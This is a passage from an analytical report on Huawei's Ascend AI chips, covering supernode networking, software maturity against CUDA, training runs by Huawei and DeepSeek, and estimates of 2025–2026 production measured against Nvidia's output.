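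Delays are a bigger problem than bandwidth. In Huawei Cloud's test, a die should have needed a few tens of microseconds at full speed to send its data to the experts in one layer. This step took 234 microseconds on average and up to 1,231, mainly because every die has to wait for the slowest. Collecting the results took 312 microseconds on average and up to 2,939. Together, the two steps accounted for about 36% of the decode time.

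Nvidia's customers use the same technique. DeepSeek spread its decode work over 144 H800s in 18 servers, despite the slow links between them, and an NVL72 can spread experts over 72 much faster chips. Huawei's larger supernode can spread them over more chips, and Huawei has a greater need to do so because each of its chips is weaker.

### What changes at 8,192 chips

Huawei can't connect the 8,192 chips planned for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD just by adding servers to the CloudMatrix384 design. Each second-level switch in the CloudMatrix384 has 48 ports, one for each of the 48 servers, so no ports are left for more servers. A larger non-blocking network would need either switches with more ports or a third level of switches and many more transceivers.

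According to Epoch AI, Huawei connects the chips in a hierarchy. A cabinet holds 64 chips, 16 cabinets form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Each chip can send 1 terabyte per second into the network, but a chip at the far end may not receive the data at that speed. The bandwidth between any two given chips and the bisection bandwidth (the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other) would be more informative, but Huawei publishes neither.

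The missing figures could change the verdict on the system. Suppose that the links out of each 1,024-chip group can carry 250 gigabytes a second per chip. If every chip sent data evenly to all the others, seven-eighths of it would leave the group, so each chip could send at most:

250 / (7/8) ≈ 286 gigabytes per second

That would be less than on the CloudMatrix384. If the software kept most traffic within a cabinet, each chip might get close to the full terabyte. Serving may not suffer much, since a decode group like Zuo and colleagues' would fit in three cabinets and the SuperPoD could run many copies at once. A single job that needs all 8,192 chips would depend much more on the slow links.

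Huawei has shipped smaller versions. It first publicly showed a working Atlas 950 in July 2026, with 1,024 chips and 1,000 petaflops at 8-bit precision, according to *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”* (李, 2026). In September it said Atlas 950 supernodes were in commercial use, according to *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (TechNode, 2026). A cloud service on Ascend 950 clusters opened to customers outside China on 30 November, according to *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (TechNode, 2026).

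None of these announcements describes a working machine with 8,192 chips. The system Huawei prepared for an October conference again had 1,024, with a stated maximum of 8,192, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). The first cluster built on the 950DT started work in mid-November and cost 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million (ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026)). At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, this would pay for at most 7,500 chips, even if nothing were spent on the network or building. The full-size SuperPoD, which Huawei promised for the fourth quarter of 2026, had probably not reached a customer by the end of November.

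Nvidia's racks are improving quickly, so Huawei needs the larger configurations to clearly beat the newest one on arithmetic. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has a peak of about 1,260 petaflops at 8 bits, more than the 1,024-chip Atlas 950. If the 1,024-chip machine uses the 950DT, it still has about 2.6 times the Rubin rack's memory bandwidth, but with the 950PR the two would be almost equal.

Huawei's next supernode may be smaller than it first announced. In 2025 the company announced an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with 15,488 chips, but the Ascend 960 supernode it presented in September 2026 has 4,096.

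### The costs of scale

In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system, which would have linked 256 H100s through two levels of switches, but never put it into production. SemiAnalysis attributes the decision to cost, power use and the unreliability of so many optical transceivers. Huawei has accepted these drawbacks because it can't buy or make chips powerful enough to avoid them.

The optics alone use a lot of electricity. For the Ascend 960 supernode, Huawei has moved the optical parts closer to the chips. Huawei says 5,500 of the new units replace 40,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. An entire CloudMatrix384 uses about that much.

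More parts also mean more failures. In an example cited by 陶, Meta's cluster of about 16,000 chips stopped 419 times in 54 days while training Llama 3.1. At the same rate per chip, a CloudMatrix384 would stop about once every five days and an 8,192-chip system about four times a day. Huawei Cloud's first serving software restarted a whole cluster whenever one chip failed. Later versions can continue decoding with fewer chips, and after a brief network fault they repeat only the last step.

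The extra floor space is easier to accept. A CloudMatrix384 does about a tenth as much arithmetic per rack as an NVL72, and the full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would cover 1,000 square metres, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. But spreading the chips out makes them easier to cool, since a CloudMatrix384 rack draws about 35 kilowatts on average and an NVL72 draws 145. Huawei also sells a smaller supernode of up to 96 chips, the Atlas 850E, for data centres with only air cooling.

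SemiAnalysis argues that the extra electricity matters little in China, which has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole US grid has. The numbers support this. Enough NVL72s to match a CloudMatrix384's 16-bit rate would draw about 242 kilowatts, so Huawei's system needs an extra 317. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it all year costs:

317 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.08 ≈ $220,000

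Morgan Stanley values a 910C at $15,000, so the 384 packages are worth about $5.8 million and the yearly penalty is roughly 4% of that. If all 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 drew as much power as a 910C does in a supernode, they would need about 2.2 gigawatts. China adds many times that much generating capacity in a typical year.

The argument is weaker for a data centre with a limited grid connection, or for a foreign buyer who pays more for power. It also doesn't address the shortage of chips. Each CloudMatrix384 uses 3,072 stacks of HBM, compared with 576 for an NVL72, and Huawei's supply of memory is much tighter than China's supply of electricity.

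## Software and the record of training runs

Adding chips to a system only helps if software can keep them busy. Most AI developers write code for Nvidia's chips, so a customer who buys Ascends usually has to adapt existing code to run on them.

### From a model's code to the chip

Developers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, using general operations like the multiplication of two matrices. Several layers of software then turn that description into instructions for a particular chip:

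| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes the model and runs the training loop | PyTorch | PyTorch with a Huawei adapter |
| Graph compiler | Orders the operations and merges some of them | torch.compile | npugraph_ex |
| Kernels | Carry out single operations on the chip | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN's operator libraries |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |

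Huawei first released CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) in 2018. It provides the kernels, the communication library and Ascend C, a language for writing new kernels. A model that uses only common operations may need few changes to run on Ascend, but a model with an operation that has no good kernel takes more work.

For their atomic simulation, Liu and colleagues had to generate random numbers on the servers' general-purpose processors because Huawei's CANN software had no high-quality generator. On Nvidia chips, a standard library generates them on the chip. The team also had to store its data in 16 bits because Ascend's vector units couldn't process 8-bit integers.

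The American chipmaker AMD had a similar problem when DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026. AMD's MI355X had no working kernels for several of V4's operations and fell back on slow general-purpose code, which gave each user only one or two tokens a second. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that AMD's engineers replaced that code and made the same chip more than 100 times as fast within 26 days. Nvidia had trouble too, when one of its own serving programs produced corrupted answers for over a week because a kernel was written for a smaller model and engineers had removed the check that would have prevented the error.

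Huawei's software stack, CANN, ran DeepSeek's V4 on the day of its release. So did Nvidia's CUDA, and TrendForce reports that the Chinese chip designers Cambricon and Hygon also supported the model that day. Shan and colleagues count only CANN and CUDA, which is too few, and say that only CUDA ran DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on their release days. DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind, which gave Huawei help that AMD lacked. The result is therefore weak evidence of how quickly CANN could support a model from a laboratory that doesn't work with Huawei.

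### What outside developers can use

Huawei began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025, which lets outsiders find and fix faults. The largest outside contribution came on 30 September 2026, when DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its tools, including DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication, FlashMLA for attention and DeepEP for sending tokens to experts on other chips. Each Ascend version matches a tool that DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia chips, according to Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026).

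DeepSeek also added Ascend support to TileLang, a language in which programmers describe a kernel as operations on blocks of data and leave much of the detail to a compiler. Huawei opened Ascend C and the chip's lower-level instructions for this work. A shared language makes it easier to switch between Nvidia and Ascend in either direction.

Analysts disagree about how good the software is. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed", while Epoch AI puts CANN years behind CUDA. Both can be right, because Shan and Patel examined the software that serves DeepSeek's models, on which Huawei and DeepSeek have spent the most effort. Unusual models, and simulations like Liu and colleagues', depend on parts of CANN that far fewer people have used.

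Shan and Patel found many variants of Huawei's Ascend 950 with different core counts, cache sizes and memory. They think some exist because only a fraction of dies and memory stacks meet the full specification. A kernel tuned for one variant may leave cores idle on another.

### Nvidia-style threads on the 950

The vector units in older Ascends apply each instruction to a whole row of numbers, an approach called SIMD (single instruction, multiple data). One row holds 64 numbers of 32 bits each. If the program has to treat some of them differently, the unit computes both results for the whole row and uses a mask to choose between them. A long calculation that only one number needs is therefore done for all 64.

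The 950 also supports SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), the approach CUDA uses, in which each thread can take its own branches. So a programmer can keep the structure of a CUDA kernel instead of redesigning it around long rows of data.

Developers still have to recompile CUDA programs for the Ascend 950 and replace every call to an Nvidia library. They also have to retune the fastest kernels, because Ascend's matrix and vector units are separate cores that each run their own code. SIMT should therefore help most with irregular operations and least with large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a language model's arithmetic.

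The 950 also has a separate engine that moves data between chips and sums it along the way. This could free the vector cores that a 910C has to devote to communication, and for large systems it may matter as much as the 950's better-publicised changes.

### From peak rate to useful training

Utilization measures how much of a cluster's peak arithmetic rate goes into training the model:

utilization = useful operations per second / (number of chips × peak rate)

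Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two produce the model's prediction, and four calculate how to change the parameters. Operations that the software repeats to save memory don't count as useful.

The best-documented training run on Ascend is Huawei's own Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters. According to *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a paper by the company's Pangu team, it trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 chips at a utilization of 52%. The job required:

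6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations

The chips had 64 GB of memory each and sat eight to a server, like the 910B. At the 910B's maximum 16-bit rate of about 390 trillion operations a second, the cluster did:

8,192 × 390 trillion × 0.52 ≈ 1.66 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second

Dividing the first figure by the second gives 6.4 million seconds, or about 75 days without interruptions. The 910B comes in several versions, and a 20% slower one would have needed 93 days. At the same utilization, about 3,200 H100s could have done the work in 75 days.

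Much of the team's effort went into reducing idle time. It ran 128 copies of the model, each divided into eight stages like an assembly line. Each batch goes down the line to produce predictions, then back up it to work out the corrections. The later stages are therefore idle at the start and end of each training step, and the earlier ones are idle in between. With p stages and n batches passing through them, the idle share is:

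(p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

With eight stages and 16 batches, the chips are idle 30% of the time. The team then gave each group of chips six smaller, non-adjacent pieces of the model. This cut the idle share to 6.8%, as using six times as many batches would have. With some further balancing, the change brought utilization to 43%. Merged kernels, some of which compute and communicate at the same time, accounted for much of the later rise to 52%. At 43% utilization, the run would have taken about 90 days.

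### Huawei's mixture-of-experts model

Huawei's larger model, Pangu Ultra MoE, has 718 billion parameters and is a harder test than Pangu Ultra, because mixture-of-experts models need constant communication between chips and some experts get more work than others. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), also by the Pangu team, reports a utilization of 18.9% on about 4,000 chips before tuning and 30% on about 6,000 afterwards. The tuned system processed 1.46 million tokens a second, so a trillion tokens would take about eight days.

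The team designed the model to suit the 910B. It used a simulator to compare around 10,000 model shapes and chose one with wide layers, because the chip has a lot of computing power relative to its memory and network bandwidth. It also recommends dimensions in multiples of 256, which divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that the matrix units process. A laboratory using its own model design would probably start well below 30%.

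Both papers report complete training, including the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Pangu Ultra's run had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's error that can ruin a run. The team credits changes to the model, so the absence of spikes doesn't indicate how often the hardware failed.

Huawei rates both models as comparable to DeepSeek-R1 based on its own tests. Some of Pangu Ultra's scores look suspicious. On one set of reading questions, it scored 97% before post-training, while none of the three rival models exceeded 75%, so its training data may have included similar questions. If so, the claim about the model's quality would be weaker, but the run would still be evidence that thousands of Ascends can complete a long training run. The runs are weak evidence of SMIC's manufacturing ability, though, since most 910Bs probably have TSMC dies.

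### The failed R2 run

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, so it went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The account comes from an August 2025 Financial Times report that relied on unnamed sources.

The story is plausible, but Epoch AI doesn't say how many chips DeepSeek used or which type, how far the run got before it failed, or whether the fault lay in the chips, the network or CANN. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek was pretraining a new model or running reinforcement learning on an existing one, as it had done to make R1.

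Huawei had trained Pangu Ultra on Ascend chips by April 2025, so the chips could handle a large training run. But Huawei had designed that model for its own chips and had years of experience with its own software. DeepSeek had built its methods around Nvidia's chips and software, including 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the Ascend 910B and 910C lack. The most likely explanation is that porting those methods to Ascend would have taken too long for DeepSeek's schedule.

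### Which stages of DeepSeek's models ran on Ascend

News reports about DeepSeek and Ascend often fail to distinguish between pretraining, post-training and inference. Pretraining builds a model from trillions of tokens and takes most of the computation. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, adjusts the pretrained model with much less data. Inference, also called serving, runs the model without training it further.

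| Model | Pretraining | Post-training | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1 | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia and Ascend |
| V4 | Not disclosed, probably Nvidia | DeepSeek's not disclosed; an outside team's on Ascend | Nvidia and Ascend |
| V4.1 Flash | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Ascend, possibly others |
| V5 | Reportedly planned for Ascend | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

During the Lunar New Year holiday of 2025, Huawei and DeepSeek got DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models running inference on more than 3,000 Ascend chips in about three days, according to a book by the academic Fang Xingdong that Eastmoney cites. Part of DeepSeek's V4 service has run on Ascend since the model's release. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascend. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes it as the production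 code for V4.1 Flash.

DeepSeek said its operations had proved that Ascend can serve models to the highest standards, according to Chu (2026), *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Publishing working inference code makes the claim easier to check, but has no bearing on training.

*DeepSeek V4*, a post on the blog zerofuturetech, says that the V4 paper doesn't name the hardware used for pretraining and that the hardware was almost certainly Nvidia's. The post infers this from CUDA's maturity and has no direct evidence. It also claims that DeepSeek confirmed equal performance on Nvidia and Ascend. The results it cites show only that a new way of distributing experts made both platforms 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as before, which doesn't mean they are equally fast.

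Ascend chips have been used for post-training at least once. In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a team had adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on a cluster of 1,000 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). James describes the team as Huawei-led, but Eastmoney reports that a Shenzhen college's project team led the work, with Huawei as one of several partners. Eastmoney also notes that the work involved no pretraining.

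The claim is believable as far as memory goes. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself, its correction and the optimizer's records:

1.6 trillion × 16 bytes ≈ 26 TB

The cluster's 128 TB left plenty of room for intermediate results. But we can't tell how efficient the run was without the number of tokens, the duration or the utilization. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) presents the run as progress in a field where Chinese chipmakers were still struggling.

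### The plan for V5

DeepSeek's V5 may be the next test, since the company reportedly plans to train it on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) credits the news to STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet that cited several unnamed industry sources. Eastmoney republished what appears to be the same report, so its article is not independent confirmation. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the 950 would be the core hardware and that full training could come in 2027.

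Finding enough chips probably won't be the main obstacle to training V5. If the model uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens, training will take 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A 950DT has a peak of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so at 30% utilization it would perform 300 trillion a second, and about 3,900 chips could finish in 90 days. A model that needs ten times the computation would take 39,000 chips, still a small share of a year's Ascend output. The parameter and token counts are assumptions, and any work that needs 16-bit numbers would take longer.

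According to Eastmoney, successfully pretraining DeepSeek's V5 on Ascend would show for the first time that a top Chinese model can be pretrained on Chinese chips. Huawei would say that Pangu already showed this. V5 would still be better evidence, because DeepSeek is independent of Huawei and has reportedly tried Ascend once before and given up on it.

The public record of large training runs on Ascend is short. The AI companies iFlytek and Zhipu have also announced models trained on the chips, but these cases are the most informative:

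| Model | Parameters | Stage | Chips | Tokens | Utilization | Duration | Origin of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | All | 8,192 | 13.2 trillion | 52% | About 75 days (calculated) | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion | All | About 6,000 | – | 30% | About 8 days per trillion tokens (calculated) | Huawei |
| DeepSeek R2 | – | Unclear, not completed | – | – | – | – | Unnamed sources |
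| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Post-training | 1,000 | – | – | – | Shenzhen government |
| DeepSeek V5 | – | Pretraining, planned | – | – | – | – | Unnamed sources |

### Will scarcity improve CANN?

Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software lead to its customers. Leading laboratories push its chips hard and expose faults, and Nvidia uses what it learns to improve CUDA and its next chips. Export controls could give Huawei the same benefit by pushing more Chinese work onto Ascend. Chinese laboratories may also be more willing than Western ones to share their model designs. According to *Part 2* in the newsletter aiproem, this process has begun, although CANN has not caught up with CUDA.

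DeepSeek's tools support the argument, and the company has a strong motive to keep developing them. In April 2026 it said that a shortage of high-end computing capacity was limiting its V4-Pro service, and that it expected Ascend 950 supernodes to ease the shortage later in the year. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software by 2028, or even 2027.

Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI. A laboratory with both kinds of chip has good reason to serve its models on Ascend and keep its Nvidia chips for training. If a new serving system performs badly, engineers can switch users back to the old one while they fix the problem, but a failed pretraining run can waste months of a cluster's time and delay the next model.

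This choice affects which parts of CANN improve, because Huawei gets plenty of feedback on serving but much less on pretraining, where its software needs it most. DeepSeek's published kernels will also help other laboratories, especially those with similar models. A V5 run on thousands of 950s would give Huawei far more useful information about training, even if it failed.

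## How many Ascends are made and how much computing they add

Huawei publishes specifications and launch dates for its Ascend chips but not production figures. The available totals come from outside analysts and from people who know the company's plans. For 2025, they range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips.

### The estimates side by side

In November 2024, Fortune's *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI product* reported that Huawei aimed to make hundreds of thousands of Ascends. More detailed accounts followed in September 2025, when Patel and colleagues published shipment estimates and Bloomberg described Huawei's production plans in an article that Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. In March 2026, the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK cited two insiders on Huawei's plans for the 950PR. According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal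 reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI's own model gives the same total.

| Year | Origin | Date | Number | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 507,000 | All Ascends, shipped | Their own data |
| 2025 | US officials | Mid-2025 | About 200,000 | Ascends | Not published |
| 2025 | Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | About 300,000 | 910Cs only | Unnamed insiders |
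| 2025 | Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | Up to 1 million | Dies, including stock | Unnamed insiders |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | All Ascends, shipped | Their own data and forecast |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | All Ascends, made | Estimate |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Under 1 million | All Ascends, without more foreign HBM | Forecast from memory supply |
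| 2026 | Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | 600,000 | 910Cs only | Huawei's plan |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies, including stock | Huawei's plan |
| 2026 | RTHK | March 2026 | 750,000 | 950PRs only, shipped | Huawei's plan |
| 2026 | Wall Street Journal | – | 1.5 million | All Ascends, shipped | Huawei's expectation |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | All Ascends, made | Model of memory supply |

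All figures for 2026 are plans or forecasts. News reports from late that year cover supply problems and individual projects, not total shipments.

### Why the 2025 figures differ

Some of the 2025 figures may describe the same chips. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei had told customers it could sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, which matches the US estimate. Huawei reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly for state projects. At two dies each, these 300,000 chips use 600,000 dies. If the rest of Bloomberg's million dies went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei could have made up to 700,000 Ascends. The US officials may have counted only the 910Cs for outside customers, though nothing confirms this.

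Patel and colleagues' estimate is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. Their total of 805,000 includes 653,000 910Cs, more than twice Bloomberg's number. They must be counting packages, because their memory estimates allow eight stacks for each 910C. If they were counting dies, 653,000 would make only about 327,000 910Cs, close to Bloomberg's number. At two dies each, their 910Cs alone would need 1.3 million dies, more than Bloomberg's maximum for all Ascends. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 supports theirs only weakly, because its model uses many of SemiAnalysis's figures.

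Huawei's revenue is a rough check on the figure of 200,000 chips. Its AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). That would be $37,500 per chip, two and a half times Morgan Stanley's $15,000 valuation of a 910C. Unless the revenue includes whole servers, 200,000 looks much too low for all Ascends.

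If a 910B sells for half as much as a 910C, Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs and 400,000 910Bs would bring in $7.5 billion, and the mix that Patel and colleagues describe $10.9 billion. This favours Bloomberg's account only somewhat, because a 30% discount would make the higher count fit, and Huawei may not book revenue on the chips it keeps.

### Two routes to 1.5 million

Bloomberg's 2026 plan had two parts: 600,000 910Cs with two dies each, and 100,000 units of a new chip with four:

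600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1.6 million dies

Bloomberg linked the new chip to the 950DT, which has only two compute dies, so its sources may have counted input and output dies as well.

Epoch AI's 1.5 million packages would need 3 million compute dies, nearly twice Bloomberg's number. The difference comes almost entirely from the 950PR, which Bloomberg's account left out. The two agree fairly well on the chips with fast memory, with Epoch AI at 750,000 packages and 1.5 million dies, and Bloomberg at 700,000 packages and 1.6 million dies.

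Epoch AI's total matches the Wall Street Journal's, but the two are not fully independent. Half of Epoch AI's total is the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly planned to ship, and the Journal's number is also Huawei's expectation. If Huawei was too optimistic, both totals are too high.

The figure of 750,000 chips may have been too high. RTHK's sources expected full-scale shipments of the 950PR to begin only in the second half of the year. To ship nearly all 750,000 in those six months, Huawei would have to deliver about 125,000 a month. In September, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

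The 2026 revenue forecast of about $12 billion, reported by the Financial Times, also looks low for 1.5 million chips. It is based on orders Huawei had received by the end of April. At $15,000 for a 910C and the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, those two chips alone would bring in $12.9 billion, excluding the 950PR. Later orders could close the gap, so the forecast is a reason to treat the 1.5 million figure with caution, not to reject it.

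### From packages to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI multiplies the number of each chip by its rating in H100-equivalents:

| Chip | Packages | H100s per package | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.505 | 162,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.59 on average | about 880,000 |

The old 910C makes up 29% of the packages and 39% of the computing. Patel and colleagues' estimate of 2025 shipments comes to about 576,000 H100-equivalents. On that basis, the number of chips rises by 86% in 2026 but the computing by only 53%, because the newer chips score lower. Their estimate of 507,000 chips for 2024 comes to roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents if nearly all were 910Bs.

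For Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million chips in 2026, up from 4.5 million in 2025. It values the 2026 chips at 23 million H100-equivalents, or 3.9 per chip. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each does about 15% as much arithmetic:

(1.5 / 5.9) × (0.59 / 3.9) ≈ 0.038

Huawei's share is therefore 3.8%. Nvidia produces as much computing in two weeks as Huawei does in the year.

The average computing power of Nvidia's chips depends heavily on how many are Rubins. At 8 bits, a B300 counts as about 2.3 H100s and a Rubin as 8.8. If Nvidia sold only those two chips, an average of 3.9 implies that roughly a quarter were Rubins. Rubin began shipping late in the year. If none had shipped that year and Nvidia had sold 5.9 million B300s instead, its total would be about 13.4 million H100 equivalents and Huawei's share would be 6.6%.

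The number format matters too. At 16 bits, a Rubin counts as only four H100s, and the same mix of Nvidia chips would equal about 16 million H100s. Huawei would then have about 5.5%, assuming the 950 runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8.

Epoch AI puts Huawei's share at 6% when it uses the extremes of its confidence intervals. Those intervals don't account for the difference between peak and real performance.

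### Counting memory bandwidth instead

Measured by memory bandwidth, relative to the H100's 3.35 terabytes a second, the Ascends made in 2026 are worth:

(750,000 × 1.6 + 430,000 × 3.2 + 320,000 × 4.0) / 3.35 ≈ 1.15 million H100s

Epoch AI's figures imply about 20 million for Nvidia on the same measure, which gives Huawei nearly 6%. Epoch AI's own bandwidth result for 2026 is lower, at 1.4%, because it counts only Ascends with Chinese-made HBM.

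### Without foreign memory

The 2026 total also depends on which memory one counts:

| Ascends included | Packages | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| Without newly smuggled HBM | 1,420,000 | 840,000 | 3.7% |
| Only those without foreign memory | 990,000 | 500,000 | 2.2% |
| Only those with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 | 0.5% |

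The last row is the least certain because, according to Downing, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. If all 240,000 of these 950DTs slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's. The drop in output would understate the harm to Huawei's customers, because they need the 950DT for decode and training.

Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM alone to still support output of only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of its intervals, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much computing power every year from 2026 to 2028.

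This case probably understates what Huawei could make from Chinese parts, because it leaves out chips with slower memory. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap of another such chip after the 950PR. But the 960PR, which Huawei announced in September 2026, appears to be one, with a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth. Each 960PR would count as about one H100. If Huawei made 750,000 of them in 2028, its output from Chinese parts would rise to about 1.75 million H100-equivalents, still less than 2% of Nvidia's.

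In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, all of Huawei's 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents come from Ascend 980s. At the chip speed Epoch AI assumed, that would be about 3 million to 4.5 million chips.

Several of the assumptions now look generous. Huawei has since announced an 8-bit speed for the 980 that is about 10% lower than the calculation implies. The case also assumes that China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month, but some forecasts put its capacity at 1.4 million. At that lower number, Huawei's output would be roughly 8 million to 13 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also compares Huawei's output in 2030 with Nvidia's in 2028, and Nvidia will probably have grown by 2030.

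### Where the chips are

Ascends that have been made or shipped may not be in use yet, because they can sit in a warehouse or wait for a building or a power connection. The closest figure to a national count of installed Ascends is Huawei's tally of more than 1,000 supernodes by September 2026. Huawei had already deployed supernodes in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia's Void in China* (2025).

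If all of them are full, they hold at least 384,000 910Cs, with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. These chips would be more than a third of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to have made by the end of 2026. The rest could be in ordinary servers, in storage or not yet built.

The supernode count doesn't settle the dispute over how many chips Huawei made in 2025. At the US officials' rate of 200,000 a year, Huawei would have made about 350,000 910Cs between January 2025 and September 2026. If all of them went into supernodes, they would nearly fill 1,000.

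Fewer than 17,000 Ascends can be traced to a particular cluster, less than 1% of the 2.8 million in the estimates for 2024 to 2026. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on 8,192 chips, the Shenzhen team used 1,000 to adjust DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and the first 950DT cluster has at most about 7,500. The evidence for these three comes from the operator, a local government or the price of the project.

The largest buyers disclose even less. Alibaba and Tencent have used Ascends mostly to run finished models, according to Bloomberg's sources. Insiders cited by RTHK said that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR. Neither report gives the number of chips each company has installed.

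DeepSeek, whose plans are the most specific, intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, and the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. The cluster would be one of the largest known Ascend clusters, but at about 81,000 H100-equivalents it would equal little more than one day of Nvidia's output.

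DeepSeek wants these chips to serve users and has no current plan to train models on them. But its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek may therefore want considerably more than 160,000 chips.

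### What China would otherwise have bought

Ascends could substitute for Nvidia's chips in China without matching Nvidia's worldwide output, since China would have bought only part of it. But matching the chips Nvidia did sell to China would not be enough, because export rules had weakened them. Nvidia sold an estimated 1 million H20s in 2024, according to Gulf News. An H20 does only 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, so these were equivalent to 150,000 H100s, compared with roughly 200,000 for that year's Ascends. The H20s had five times as much total memory bandwidth as the Ascends.

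Without the export controls, Chinese companies could have bought full-strength Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Nvidia said its revenue forecast for the quarter to July 2025 would have been $8 billion higher without the restrictions, according to Fortune (2025). That is $32 billion at an annual rate. SemiAnalysis estimated that modified chips could earn Nvidia up to $30 billion a year in China, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory*.

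At about $40,000 each, $30 billion would buy 750,000 B300s, worth 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The lost sales were of weaker chips, so this calculation shows only what the same money could buy without the rules. Another approach is to assume that China would have taken a fixed share of Nvidia's output:

| Nvidia chips China might have bought | H100-equivalents | Ascends of the same year as a share |
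|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100s in 2024, instead of H20s | 1 million | 20% |
| $30 billion of B300s in 2026 | 1.7 million | 52% |
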